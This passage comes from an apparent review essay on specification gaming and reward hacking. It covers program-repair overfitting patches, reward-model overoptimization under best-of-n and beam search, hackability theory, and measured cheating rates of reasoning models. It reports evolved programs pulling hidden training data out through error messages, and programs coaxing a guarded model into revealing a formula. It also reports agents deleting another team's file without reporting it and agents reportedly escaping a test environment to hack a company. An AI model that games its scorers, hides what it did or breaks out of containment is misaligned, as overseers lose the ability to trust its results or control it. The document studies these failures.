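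Their other experiment shows how much the task can matter. The models had to discover equations from data, and the evaluator's fitting method kept getting a frequency in one equation wrong. In an early No-analysis run on this problem, an error report revealed the evaluator's location. Later programs searched the task directory, loaded the training data (which this version was not allowed to see), and sent back their calculations in error messages. The frequency they found then spread to the other two islands. Programs in six other runs looked for data files but didn't find any.

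The frequency helped find the intended equation, so an engineer who only wanted the equation might not mind. But it spoiled the experiment, which was supposed to measure how well the models did without access to the data. Peng and colleagues discarded the original No-analysis runs and repeated them with stricter rules.

### Learning about the evaluator from its feedback

In the repeated runs, a crash returned only the error type and its location in the candidate program, plus a message if the evaluator itself had rejected the program. A new check blocked programs that tried to open files. Across 3,988 evaluations, 14 programs in six runs still tried to extract information, and one of these programs guessed three locations for the training data. None of them got any data back, and each time the model noted this and went back to the task.

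On the equation with the difficult frequency, the model now tried one value after another, using each score to choose the next. It started this search on its 54th submission and had found the frequency accurately enough by its 107th. With less feedback, it needed many more evaluations, but it solved the problem using only the scores it was meant to have.

Restricting feedback makes some exploits harder to discover but no less rewarding. A model that already has a file's path, or guesses it correctly, can find the file without an error message. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that only a proper sandbox would enforce the limits on file access. Shorter error reports also make ordinary mistakes harder to fix.

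The AlphaEvolve researchers faced a similar trade-off in a guessing game. The evolved programs had to identify a hidden mathematical function, and could pay to question a cheap language model that knew it. The model had instructions never to reveal the full function, but the programs found questions that made it repeat the formula. After that, the best programs were the ones that tricked it fastest. The researchers limited the answers to "yes" or "no", which seemed to work better, although the model often answered incorrectly.

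A score alone can reveal information about hidden data. In bin packing, a program sees each item as it arrives, so it could be written to pack well if the first item is large and badly if the first item is small. The score would then show which it was. If each evaluation revealed one such fact, the 90 evaluations in a run would reveal very little about the 12,000 item sizes in the hidden set. The hidden data would be less protected if the set were small or the search much longer.

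## Different searches on the same task

Most of the experiments described so far tested one or two kinds of search, and each experiment used its own task. Automated program repair comes closer to a fair comparison, because researchers have run several kinds of search on the same bugs with the same tests. A repair system takes a program that fails at least one of its tests and searches for a patch, usually a small code change, that makes the program pass them all.

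### Plausible and correct patches

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) calls a patch *plausible* if the patched program gives the right output on every test, and *correct* if it fixes the bug. A plausible but incorrect patch is an exploit of the test suite. It is also called an "overfitting patch", a term that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) traces to earlier work by Smith and others. Such a patch may just contain an ordinary bug, as in the experiments by Stroebl and colleagues.

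Qi and colleagues examined three systems that build patches out of the program's existing code, by deleting statements or copying them from elsewhere:

- GenProg uses genetic programming, which is evolutionary search over programs.
- RSRepair picks its edits at random.
- AE works through the possible edits in a fixed order and skips those it recognises as equivalent.

GenProg's developers had reported fixing 55 of 105 bugs in eight large C programs. Qi and colleagues found correct patches for only 2 of those 55. These figures count bugs, though later papers often quote them as counts of patches. GenProg had produced 414 patches, of which 110 were plausible and 5 were correct.

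The other 304 patches didn't even pass the tests. GenProg had accepted them because the software that ran the tests was flawed, which made the check they had to pass weaker than the tests themselves. For the image library libtiff, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only whether the program exited with a success code, not whether its output was right. The script that tested PHP, a programming language, was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it with the patched version of the language. A patch could therefore make the script report success when a test had failed, or crash it in a way that looked like success.

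Qi and colleagues found that most of the plausible patches were equivalent to deleting one piece of code or making a function return early. This was true of 104 of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 37 of RSRepair's 44 and 22 of AE's 27. Typically, one test triggered a bug in a feature that no other test used, so deleting the feature made every test pass. One patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow from libtiff, which brought back an old security hole. Another left the compression program gzip unable to decompress any non-empty file.

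Qi and colleagues then built Kali, which can only remove functionality. It forces a branch to always go one way, inserts an early return, or deletes a statement. It never had more than 1,700 patches to try for a bug. Kali found plausible and correct patches for at least as many bugs as any of the three older systems.

### Six systems on one benchmark

Two later systems, SPR and Prophet, can also write new conditions and replace values. They search the same set of patches in different orders. SPR follows a ranking its designers wrote by hand, while Prophet learned its ranking from 777 patches written by human programmers.

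Long and Rinard's published results count 69 bugs, not 105. *Staged Program Repair with Condition Synthesis* explains that the other 36 entries were deliberate changes to what the program did. One of these changes removed support for two-digit years. All four older systems got credit for a correct patch on that entry because they deleted the code, as the developers had.

| System | How it searches | Plausible / correct, all 105 entries | Plausible / correct, 69 bugs |
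|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | Genetic programming | 18 / 2 | 16 / 1 |
| RSRepair | Random search | 10 / 2 (only 24 tried) | – / 1 |
| AE | Systematic enumeration | 27 / 3 | 25 / 2 |
| Kali | Deletes functionality only | 27 / 3 | 25 / 2 |
| SPR | Hand-written ranking | 41 / 11 | 38 / 11 |
| Prophet | Ranking learned from human patches | 42 / 15 | 39 / 15 |

The table counts entries, not individual patches. For SPR and Prophet, a correct patch counts only if it was the first to pass the tests.

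Of the 69 bugs, GenProg could patch 16, and for 15 of those (94 percent) it produced only wrong patches. Prophet could patch 39, and its first passing patch was wrong for 24 of them (62 percent). Prophet therefore produced an exploit for more bugs than GenProg, even though its patches were much more likely to be correct.

### Same edits, different search

Qi, Mao and colleagues, who created RSRepair, found that its random search beat GenProg on 23 of 24 bugs, measured by how many patches each system tried and how many tests it ran. They did not measure whether the patches were correct. The audit by Qi, Long and colleagues (a different Qi) later found that for 14 of these bugs, none of the RSRepair patches it examined really passed the tests. The comparison therefore measures how quickly each search satisfied a faulty specification.

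Test results gave genetic programming little guidance on these bugs. GenProg scores a patch by the tests it passes, and for most of the bugs the original program already passed all but one. On those bugs, a partial fix scored no higher than the original program. When partial progress isn't rewarded, evolutionary search behaves much like random search. Both systems produced correct patches for the same two entries.

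Motwani, Soto and colleagues, in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, repeated the comparison on Java programs. They ran GenProg and the random search 20 times on each of 357 bugs, along with two systems that use knowledge of human patches. Par applies 12 templates based on programmers' fixes. SimFix uses patterns from frequent human changes and looks for similar code elsewhere in the program. For bugs where they could build a thorough second set of tests, they measured how many patches failed at least one of those tests:

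| System | Patches that failed the independent tests |
|---|---|
| GenProg | 75.7% |
| Random search | 80.5% |
| Par | 86.2% |
| SimFix | 53.9% |

GenProg and the random search have similar results. They use the same kinds of edit, although the random search allows only one per patch. The two systems based on human patches have the highest and lowest failure rates, so borrowing from human programmers doesn't guarantee fewer exploits. Motwani and colleagues generated the second set of tests from the developers' fixed versions, so those tests may favour patches that resemble the developers' fixes.

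Many of the patches also made the programs worse. The buggy programs passed 98.3 percent of the independent tests on average, while the patched programs passed about 96 percent.

### Same tests, different candidates

Qi, Long and colleagues tested whether better tests would help. They repaired the software that ran GenProg's tests, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again with the same random seeds. It found 13 new patches for two bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it found no patches.

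Closing the loopholes didn't lead GenProg to correct patches, because its candidates included no correct patch for most of the bugs. SPR's candidates include correct patches for 20 of the 105 entries, and GenProg could have produced only 3 of those 20. Much of SPR's advantage over GenProg in the table therefore comes from which patches it can propose.

SPR also searches its larger set efficiently. To test whether adding a condition to a line of code could help, it treats the condition as an unknown that can be true or false each time the program reaches it. If no pattern of true and false values makes the failing test pass, SPR discards every possible condition for that line at once. Otherwise, it looks for a real condition that produces such a pattern.

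SPR and Prophet allow a cleaner test of search order because they share the same candidates and tests. The candidates included a correct patch for 19 of the 69 bugs. Prophet put a correct patch first for 15 of them and SPR for 11. When Prophet's developers tried the same candidates in random order, a correct patch came first for only 7, so Prophet's order alone more than doubled the number of correct results.

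Prophet's ranking uses information that the tests don't contain. For example, it ranks patches higher if they check a value used by nearby code, because human fixes often do that. It also gives a low rank to patches that only delete code, because few of the human patches did that.

### How dense the exploits are

In *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, Long and Rinard (2016) measured how many plausible and correct patches such a search can choose from. They built 16 versions of the search space for each of the 69 bugs. For 45 bugs, no version contained a correct patch. For 15 of the other 24, no version contained more than one correct patch, and the most for any bug was four.

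Plausible patches were far more common. Long and Rinard ran Prophet for up to 12 hours on each of the 24 bugs that had a correct patch in at least one version. With the standard search space, it found:

| Programs | Plausible patches | Correct patches | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | 285 | 18 | about 1 in 16 |
| All others | 2,564 | 7 | about 1 in 370 |

Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's larger test suite, which has 8,471 tests, while none of the other programs has more than 773. The totals don't show how much individual bugs differed. One libtiff bug had more than a thousand plausible patches, whereas for some PHP bugs every plausible patch was correct.

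Search order matters less when the specification, in this case a test suite, leaves little room for exploits. Long and Rinard imagined a programmer who reads the first ten plausible patches for each bug and stops at a correct one. For the programs other than PHP, which had weaker tests, this programmer would find correct patches for 5 bugs if the patches came in Prophet's order, but for only 2.1 on average if they came in random order. For PHP, the figures were 11 and 10.4.

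### What enlarging the space did

Long and Rinard enlarged the search space mainly by letting the systems modify up to 2,000 lines of code instead of 200, and by allowing more kinds of change. Conditions in the standard space can only test whether a value equals a constant. One extension added "greater than", "less than" and comparisons between two values. Another allowed new arithmetic and logical expressions.

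The results below combine PHP with the other programs:

| Search space | Bugs with a correct patch in the space | SPR: correct patch first | Prophet: correct patch first | Prophet: wrong patch came first | Prophet: ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 19 | 11 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Standard, more conditions | 19 | 11 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| Largest | 24 | 7 | 6 | 11 | 7 |

The last two columns count only bugs that had a correct patch somewhere in the space.

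The middle row isolates the effect of exploits. The extra conditions didn't produce correct patches for any more bugs, and Prophet never ran out of time on a bug it could have fixed. But outside PHP, it found 10,968 plausible patches, up from 2,564. For four bugs, Prophet had previously found a correct patch first but now found a wrong one first. In the earlier formula, the extension raised p_e while p_i stayed roughly the same.

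The new candidates eliminated Prophet's lead but didn't change SPR's count. A ranking that works well on one set of candidates may not work as well on a larger one.

The largest space contained correct patches for five more bugs, but Prophet found a correct patch first for nine fewer. Exploits were only part of the cause, because Prophet also ran out of time on seven bugs it could in principle have fixed. A faster computer might help with those seven, but not with the eleven where Prophet found a wrong patch first.

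The basic pattern also appears on a benchmark that the repair systems' designers didn't build. In *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs*, Durieux, Martinez and colleagues (2015) ran Java versions of GenProg and Kali, as well as Nopol, which uses a logic solver to work out new conditions, on 224 bugs. They checked 42 of the 59 resulting patches by hand. Eight were correct, 26 were wrong, and they couldn't judge the other eight without expert knowledge of the programs. A later version of the paper covers 84 patches and reports correct fixes for 9 bugs.

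### Patches by language models

Language models have since taken over much of this work. Researchers usually test them on SWE-bench, a collection of 2,294 real problem reports from 12 Python projects, or on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 that human programmers checked. The model receives a report and the project's code, then writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers changed when they fixed the problem.

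Several studies have looked for wrong patches among those that pass the tests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) describes a manual review of 251 patches written by GPT-4 in a system called SWE-agent. In that review, 12.75 percent of the patches passed the tests but were wrong.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) examined three newer systems on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed for the fix. When the researchers ran all of the project's tests, 7.8 percent of the passing patches failed. They also had a language model write tests to find differences between each patch and the human one, and 29.6 percent of the patches behaved differently. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6 percent certainly incorrect. From this they estimate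 that about 11 percent of all passing patches were wrong.

One of their examples resembles GenProg's deletions. SymPy, a mathematics library, rejects points with imaginary coordinates, but when a certain setting was off, it also rejected ordinary points. The human programmer corrected the check. A system called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever the setting was off, so the library also accepted imaginary coordinates.

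Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found more wrong patches by searching for weaknesses in the tests. They had a language model write plausible but wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then write new tests to reject them. They also added tests for code that the originals didn't reach. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 percent) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 top-ranked systems. In one case, 25 patches sent a password to another program without converting it to text. They had passed the original test because it used only passwords that were already text.

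New tests can also reject good patches that differ from the human-written one. Yu and colleagues tried to prevent this by having language models judge which patches were equivalent to the human fix, then loosening any test that rejected one of them. The estimates of 8 to 20 percent depend partly on how thoroughly the researchers looked and which systems they tested.

All of these rates are far below GenProg's 94 percent. A language model is much more likely than GenProg to propose a correct patch, so fewer of its passing patches are wrong. But the share of *tasks* that end with a wrong patch is similar. GenProg produced only wrong patches for 16 of 105 entries, or 15 percent. The system at the top of the SWE-bench Verified ranking that Yu and colleagues used solved 78.8 percent of tasks under the original tests and 62.2 percent under the stronger ones, so it had wrong patches for 16.6 percent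 of tasks. The benchmarks differ too much for the close match to be meaningful, but a search whose passing patches are far more often correct can still produce wrong patches for as many tasks, because it passes the tests on more of them.

A system's observed score also didn't reliably predict its share of exploits. The top system lost 21 percent of its passing patches under the new tests, while the second-ranked system lost 16 percent and moved into first place. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests for a similar share of tasks on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, so harder tasks don't necessarily come with better tests.

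Unlike GenProg, a model on SWE-bench writes its patch from the problem report, and the benchmark uses its tests only to score the result. A wrong patch that passes therefore reflects what the model tends to propose, not selection by those particular tests.

### Many answers, one learned score

Many language-model systems do select among large numbers of answers, often using a reward model, a network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Its predictions are the specification, and they are sometimes wrong. A system can use the same reward model in several kinds of search:

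- Best-of-n sampling draws n complete answers and returns the one with the highest score.
- Beam search builds answers in steps. It scores several partial answers after each step and continues only the best ones.
- Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

For best-of-n, we can calculate how far selection moves the answers away from the model's usual ones. Let u be an answer's rank, meaning the share of the model's answers that score lower. For a single random answer, every value of u between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The best of n answers has rank u with density n u^(n−1), so the KL divergence from the original model is

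KL = ∫ n u^(n−1) log(n u^(n−1)) du = log n − (n − 1)/n

with the integral running from 0 to 1. This gives 0.19 for n = 2, 1.8 for n = 16 and 4.5 for n = 256. The formula holds for any model and any reward model, provided no two answers get the same score. If there are ties, it is an upper limit.

The same density shows how selection can help at first and then do harm. Suppose an answer's intended score equals its rank, except that the top 0.1 percent of answers are exploits with an intended score of zero. The averages for best-of-n are then:

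| n | Rank by observed score | Intended score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 31 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 0.37 |

The intended score peaks at 31 samples and then falls, while the observed score keeps rising. The candidates come from the same distribution throughout, so more search alone causes the decline.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured such curves in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying people to rate every answer, they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then optimized answers against a smaller model and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score's change from its starting value followed

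best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. Both curves rise and then fall. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Larger reward models generally allowed higher peaks.

Reinforcement learning needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold score and to pass its peak. This doesn't make reinforcement learning safer, because KL divergence can also come from changes that don't affect the score, such as a different choice between equally good phrasings. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues compared them at equal observed scores, so part of the apparent difference came from using KL divergence as the measure.

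The methods differ in how much they can raise the probability of a rare answer. Best-of-n can multiply an answer's probability by at most n. If an exploit has a probability of one in a million, best-of-256 returns it at most about once in 3,900 runs. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make the model produce the exploit almost every time. Best-of-n would need about 2.7 million samples per answer to reach the same KL divergence from the original model.

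### Searching step by step

Beam search can make some rare answers much easier to reach. Suppose an exploit takes five particular steps, each with a 1 in 10 chance. A complete answer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing all five, so the chance of finding the exploit in 16 complete answers is about 0.016 percent. If beam search instead draws 16 versions of each step, and the reward model always gives the highest score to a version that leads towards the exploit, the chance is about 36 percent. Each search generates 80 steps. Beam search also makes an intended solution easier to reach if the reward model scores its early steps highly.

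In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared these searches on mathematics problems. They used the same language model for every search and a reward model that rated each step of a solution. Beam search did better than best-of-n with a small budget, but with a large budget its advantage shrank and it often did worse.

The effect depended on how hard the problem was. On easy problems, more beam search lowered accuracy, which Snell and colleagues took as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the reward model. Some of beam search's solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long. On moderately hard problems, where the model rarely reached a correct answer by itself, beam search consistently helped. On the hardest problems, no method made much progress.

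A third method looked several steps ahead before rating each step, which should have made the ratings more accurate. It generally did worse than the others on the same budget because looking ahead used up much of the computation. All the methods had the same language model, reward model and budget, so these differences come from how each method searched. The results differed partly because the stepwise searches could reach answers that a few hundred complete samples would rarely include.

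### Selecting less aggressively

Newer work changes how the search uses the scores, without changing the language model or the reward model. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues show that the rise and fall of the true score occurs across a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. They propose "hedging", or deliberately selecting less strongly than the budget allows. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, sets the strength of selection near the point where the true score peaks, either by choosing n or by adjusting a softer version of best-of-n that picks among the samples at random but favours high scores. Finding the peak requires some information about the true score, which the reward model alone can't supply.

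*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can work well with the right n, but can end up selecting the reward model's errors when n is too large. The paper also introduces a method that limits how far a high score can raise an answer's probability, and proves that with suitable settings its guaranteed performance doesn't get worse as the number of samples grows. Both methods draw their candidates from the same language model, so the harm from extra samples depends on the selection rule as well as on which exploits the model can produce.

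## Does better search make exploits more or less likely?

Experimental results so far are mixed. A learned ranking of patches made an exploit less likely to come first, while longer planning with a flawed model made plans fail more often. Both answers have general arguments behind them, and researchers have tested some of the assumptions in each.

### The argument that better search finds more exploits

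The case for more exploits has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Specifications contain exploits with high observed scores.
2. A better search finds solutions with higher observed scores.
3. Therefore, a better search finds more exploits.

A better search finds higher scores by definition, but this makes exploits more likely only if the extra score tends to come from exploits. A search can also score higher by getting closer to the intended solution, so the effect depends on how exploits and intended solutions rank among the highest-scoring solutions under the specification.

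Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when a specification must rank some policies wrongly. They call two reward functions *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected total rewards under the two functions. If J₁ is the observed score and J₂ the intended one, switching from π to π′ looks like an improvement but makes things worse. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies the same idea to errors in a learned model.

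Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and earns a fixed number of points for each:

| Intended points (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Specified points | Hackable? | Pair in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | – |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone beats bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | – |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom beat kitchen alone |

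With the points in the last row, a robot that switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and bedroom raises its observed score from 1 to 2, but lowers its intended score from 3 to 2.5. If it then cleans the kitchen as well, both scores reach their maximum. A specification can therefore be hackable even when its best-scoring solution is the intended one, and in that case a better search helps find that solution.

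The main theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, and the set of policies has to be rich in the same sense as in the theorem on world models. Two reward functions can then avoid being hackable only if they rank all the policies identically, or if one of them gives every policy the same value. The reason is that a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

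R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and F(s, a) is how often the policy takes that action there, with later steps counting for less. Each reward function has one direction in which small changes to these frequencies raise the total reward fastest. If two reward functions have different directions, some small change raises the total reward under one and lowers it under the other.

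The theorem still holds for a designer who considers only nearly optimal policies. It doesn't hold for a finite list of policies, where Skalse and colleagues prove that there is always a kind of safe and useful simplification, a second reward function that differs from the first but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects a condition of this proof, which requires that the policies' frequencies not all lie on one line.

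An imperfect specification thus almost always ranks some pair of policies wrongly if every policy is available. The argument needs more than this, because the theorem doesn't establish how much is lost by switching to the worse policy or whether a search will ever do so. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. Some wrong rankings are also harmless. For example, a specification for washing dishes gives no credit to an agent that solves climate change, but no agent is likely to do that while learning to wash dishes.

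The errors can also be small among the policies with the highest observed scores, where they matter most. If a single policy is best on both scores, any policy whose observed score is close enough to the top also has nearly the top intended score. CoastRunners doesn't meet this condition, because circling the lagoon earns more points than any way of finishing the race.

### Agents of rising capability

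In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested whether more capable agents make these bad switches. They used reinforcement learning to train agents on four simulated tasks with nine deliberately flawed specifications. For each specification, they made the neural networks 100 to 10,000 times larger and tracked both the score it gave and the intended score. The intended score fell for five of the nine specifications as the networks grew, and for four of those it fell suddenly at a certain size.

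Pan and colleagues trained agents to control a car merging from a ramp onto a busy highway. They wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp, so highway traffic kept its speed but the car never completed its commute.

Suppose 20 cars are driving on a highway at 30 metres per second, and another car merging from the ramp would bring the speed of all 21 cars to 27. If that car stops on the ramp instead, the average speed is 28.6, so the exploit scores higher than merging. With only five cars on the highway, stopping would give an average of 25, and merging would score higher.

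The example also suggests why the change can be sudden. Selection favours merging until the search finds a policy that scores higher by stopping, and then it favours stopping. The observed score then rises slightly, while the intended score collapses. Skalse and colleagues add that reinforcement learning often settles on policies well below the best, so a better algorithm can abruptly change an agent's behaviour. One of their examples is the cheetah that learned to cartwheel.

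Sudden changes make good behaviour in a weaker agent poor evidence about a stronger one. Comparing the two scores in advance may not help either. In most of the cases Pan and colleagues checked, the observed and intended scores were positively correlated, and hacking occurred anyway. (The merging task was the exception.)

For the other four specifications, larger networks did not lower the intended score. In the Atari game Riverraid, one specification rewarded the agent for keeping its plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and the intended score was the game's own score. Larger networks steered better, survived longer and earned more points. But some agents found a bug that held the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without flying anywhere.

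Not every drop in the study is clearly an exploit. In a simulated epidemic, larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues scored this as worse because the specification left out the political damage from acting before the public could see the danger, but some governments would welcome advice to act that early.

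The study is also only a partial test of better search. A larger network can represent more policies, so it has more exploits available, much as Prophet did when Long and Rinard enlarged its search space. Pan and colleagues also gave agents more precise actions or better observations. The intended score fell, but the observed score hardly changed, so these agents weren't searching better in the sense used here.

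### Reasoning models

Evidence from language models is more recent. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* compares four openly available models with versions that their developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, mostly to reason at length before answering. It tests them in eight settings. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, a customer-service agent could choose not to send an angry customer the link for rating its work.

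The further-trained version used exploits more often in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. OLMo had the smallest increase, followed by DeepSeek at 56 percent. OLMo's earlier version had already learned from the written reasoning of two other models trained by reinforcement learning. On average, exploit rates rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others, perhaps because much of the training had involved code.

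Part of the increase came from greater ability, since some of the earlier models couldn't get far enough in a data-entry task to cheat. The later models also mentioned more often how the software would score them. The researchers couldn't determine whether training had rewarded similar exploits or had taught the models a way of reasoning that leads to them.

Three of the eight settings had no honest way to succeed. In two of them, the model had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. Because there is no intended solution to find, p_i is zero, and any solution that passes is an exploit however good the search is. These settings are useful for measuring a model's tendency to cheat, but they can't show whether a better model would solve an ordinary task honestly.

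The researchers also varied how long six models could reason. All six used exploits more often with high than with low reasoning effort, but the margins of error overlapped for three of them. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning led to fewer exploits. Two Claude models used exploits at least as often with no reasoning as with a lot. Extra reasoning gives a model more time both to find a shortcut and to recognise that it is unwanted.

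### The argument that better search finds fewer exploits

Any of three claims would support the opposite conclusion:

- Some exploits score lower than the intended solution, and a search keeps them only because it is stuck.
- A better search reaches an intended solution before it comes across an exploit.
- A language model that understands what the designers want can decline an exploit.

Some searches get stuck on exploits that score poorly. Pan and colleagues mention earlier work on three Atari games, Elevator Action, Kangaroo and Bank Heist, in which agents kept looping for a small reward although better play was possible. The lock-in in Boat Race was similar, except that laps scored only slightly higher than the exploit. A better search would escape such loops, but it would still keep an exploit that scores higher than everything else.

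Designers can also change the mix of exploits by fixing the ones they know about. If they have already fixed the easy exploits that weak searches found, those that remain are more likely to be hard to reach, and only a better search will find them.

A better search is more likely to find the intended solution first only if it improves at the task faster than it improves at cheating. Prophet's ranking achieved this on a fixed set of bugs, but the advantage may not last if people give better systems harder work. Suppose an old model solves a task in 5 percent of attempts and a new one in 50 percent, and both use an exploit in 1 percent. The exploit comes first in 17 percent of searches with the old model and 2 percent with the new one. If users then move on to tasks that the new model solves only 5 percent of the time, the figure is 17 percent again.

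### Agents whose choices decide what training reinforces

A model that declines exploits would have to keep declining them even though training rewards their use. Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* offers a reason to think this is possible. The training methods Turner considers make rewarded actions more likely, which doesn't require the agent to value reward.

Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without reward. If the task is to eat pizza, such an agent would rather have the reward than the pizza. An agent can earn a lot of reward without having this preference. Training reinforces only what the agent does, so an agent that never uses an exploit is never reinforced for using it.

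How much protection this gives depends on how often the agent slips. In the simplest case, a policy with one adjustable weight chooses the exploit with probability q, and the exploit earns Δ more reward than the intended solution. Basic policy-gradient training then changes q at the rate

dq/dt = αΔ q²(1 − q)²

where α is the learning rate. The rate is tiny when q is small, because the agent rarely tries the exploit and because a given change in the weight barely moves a small probability. With αΔ set to 1, an agent that starts by using the exploit once in 100 attempts needs about 108 units of training to reach one in two. An agent that starts at once in 10,000 needs about 10,000 units.

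Practical training methods may give less protection. When Prime Intellect secretly rewarded particular words, a word that was 17 times rarer than another took only four times as long to spread. This may be because GRPO gives a success a larger advantage when the rest of its group fails.

Critics of Turner's argument point out that a planner that looks for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to methods that don't plan with a model. According to *when is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on an online forum, the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even training without a model can produce a network that has learned to plan for reward internally.

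Another objection is that an agent may gradually learn to pay attention to its score without stumbling on a dramatic cheat. In ordinary tasks, the reward differs from what the designers want in many small ways. Whenever an answer scores well for the wrong reason, training reinforces whatever led to it.

An agent's choices can influence its own training, which can be worrying because the agent might also steer its exploration for its own ends. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) discuss this possibility in *Exploration Hacking*.

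### Knowing better and cheating anyway

A model can understand its designers' wishes without following them. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or tampered with a task's set-up. METR found that these models showed awareness that users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked about it.

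Telling a model not to cheat has had mixed results. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from MIRI, an institute that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, reports a hacking rate of 80 percent with the original prompt. The rate was the same with "Please do not cheat." It fell to 70 percent when the prompt said not to reward hack, and rose to 95 percent when the prompt asked for methods that the task's designer probably intended.

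In the eight settings for reasoning models, instructions that named the exploit worked better. They lowered the cheating rate for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low, and nearly eliminated cheating in the sales task. But designers can name only the exploits they have thought of. Giving models permission to skip impossible items also helped, bringing the rate in the data-entry task below 3 percent for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7 percent.

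Whether a model uses an exploit it understands depends on its tendencies, which training and instructions can change. EleutherAI's experiments also suggest this, because two models that found new exploits equally well on request differed widely in how often they used them unasked.

### Ability, inclination and detection

A measured rate of cheating combines three things:

measured rate = P(finds an exploit) × P(uses it, if found) × P(someone notices, if used)

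Better search mainly raises the chance of finding an exploit, but training can lower the chance of using it, and a capable model may be harder to catch. Three imaginary models show how misleading the product can be:

| Model | Finds | Uses | Noticed | Actual rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 80% | 90% | 8% | 7.2% |
| Strong, usually declines | 60% | 10% | 90% | 6% | 5.4% |
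| Strong, hard to catch | 60% | 50% | 15% | 30% | 4.5% |

The model with the lowest measured rate cheats the most.

The best recent figures on how often agents cheat come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched on December 1, 2026. Its reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and didn't report it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the figures for the Claude and Grok models below.

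| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Lack of ability probably doesn't explain the low rates. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment in July 2026 and hacked the AI company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. Training on the test items is also an unlikely explanation, because Gray Swan keeps them private. The remaining explanations are that the models are less inclined to cheat or that the test misses their cheating. The wide spread between recent models suggests that the rate depends heavily on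 how a developer trains a model, and not on capability alone.

### Following the grader

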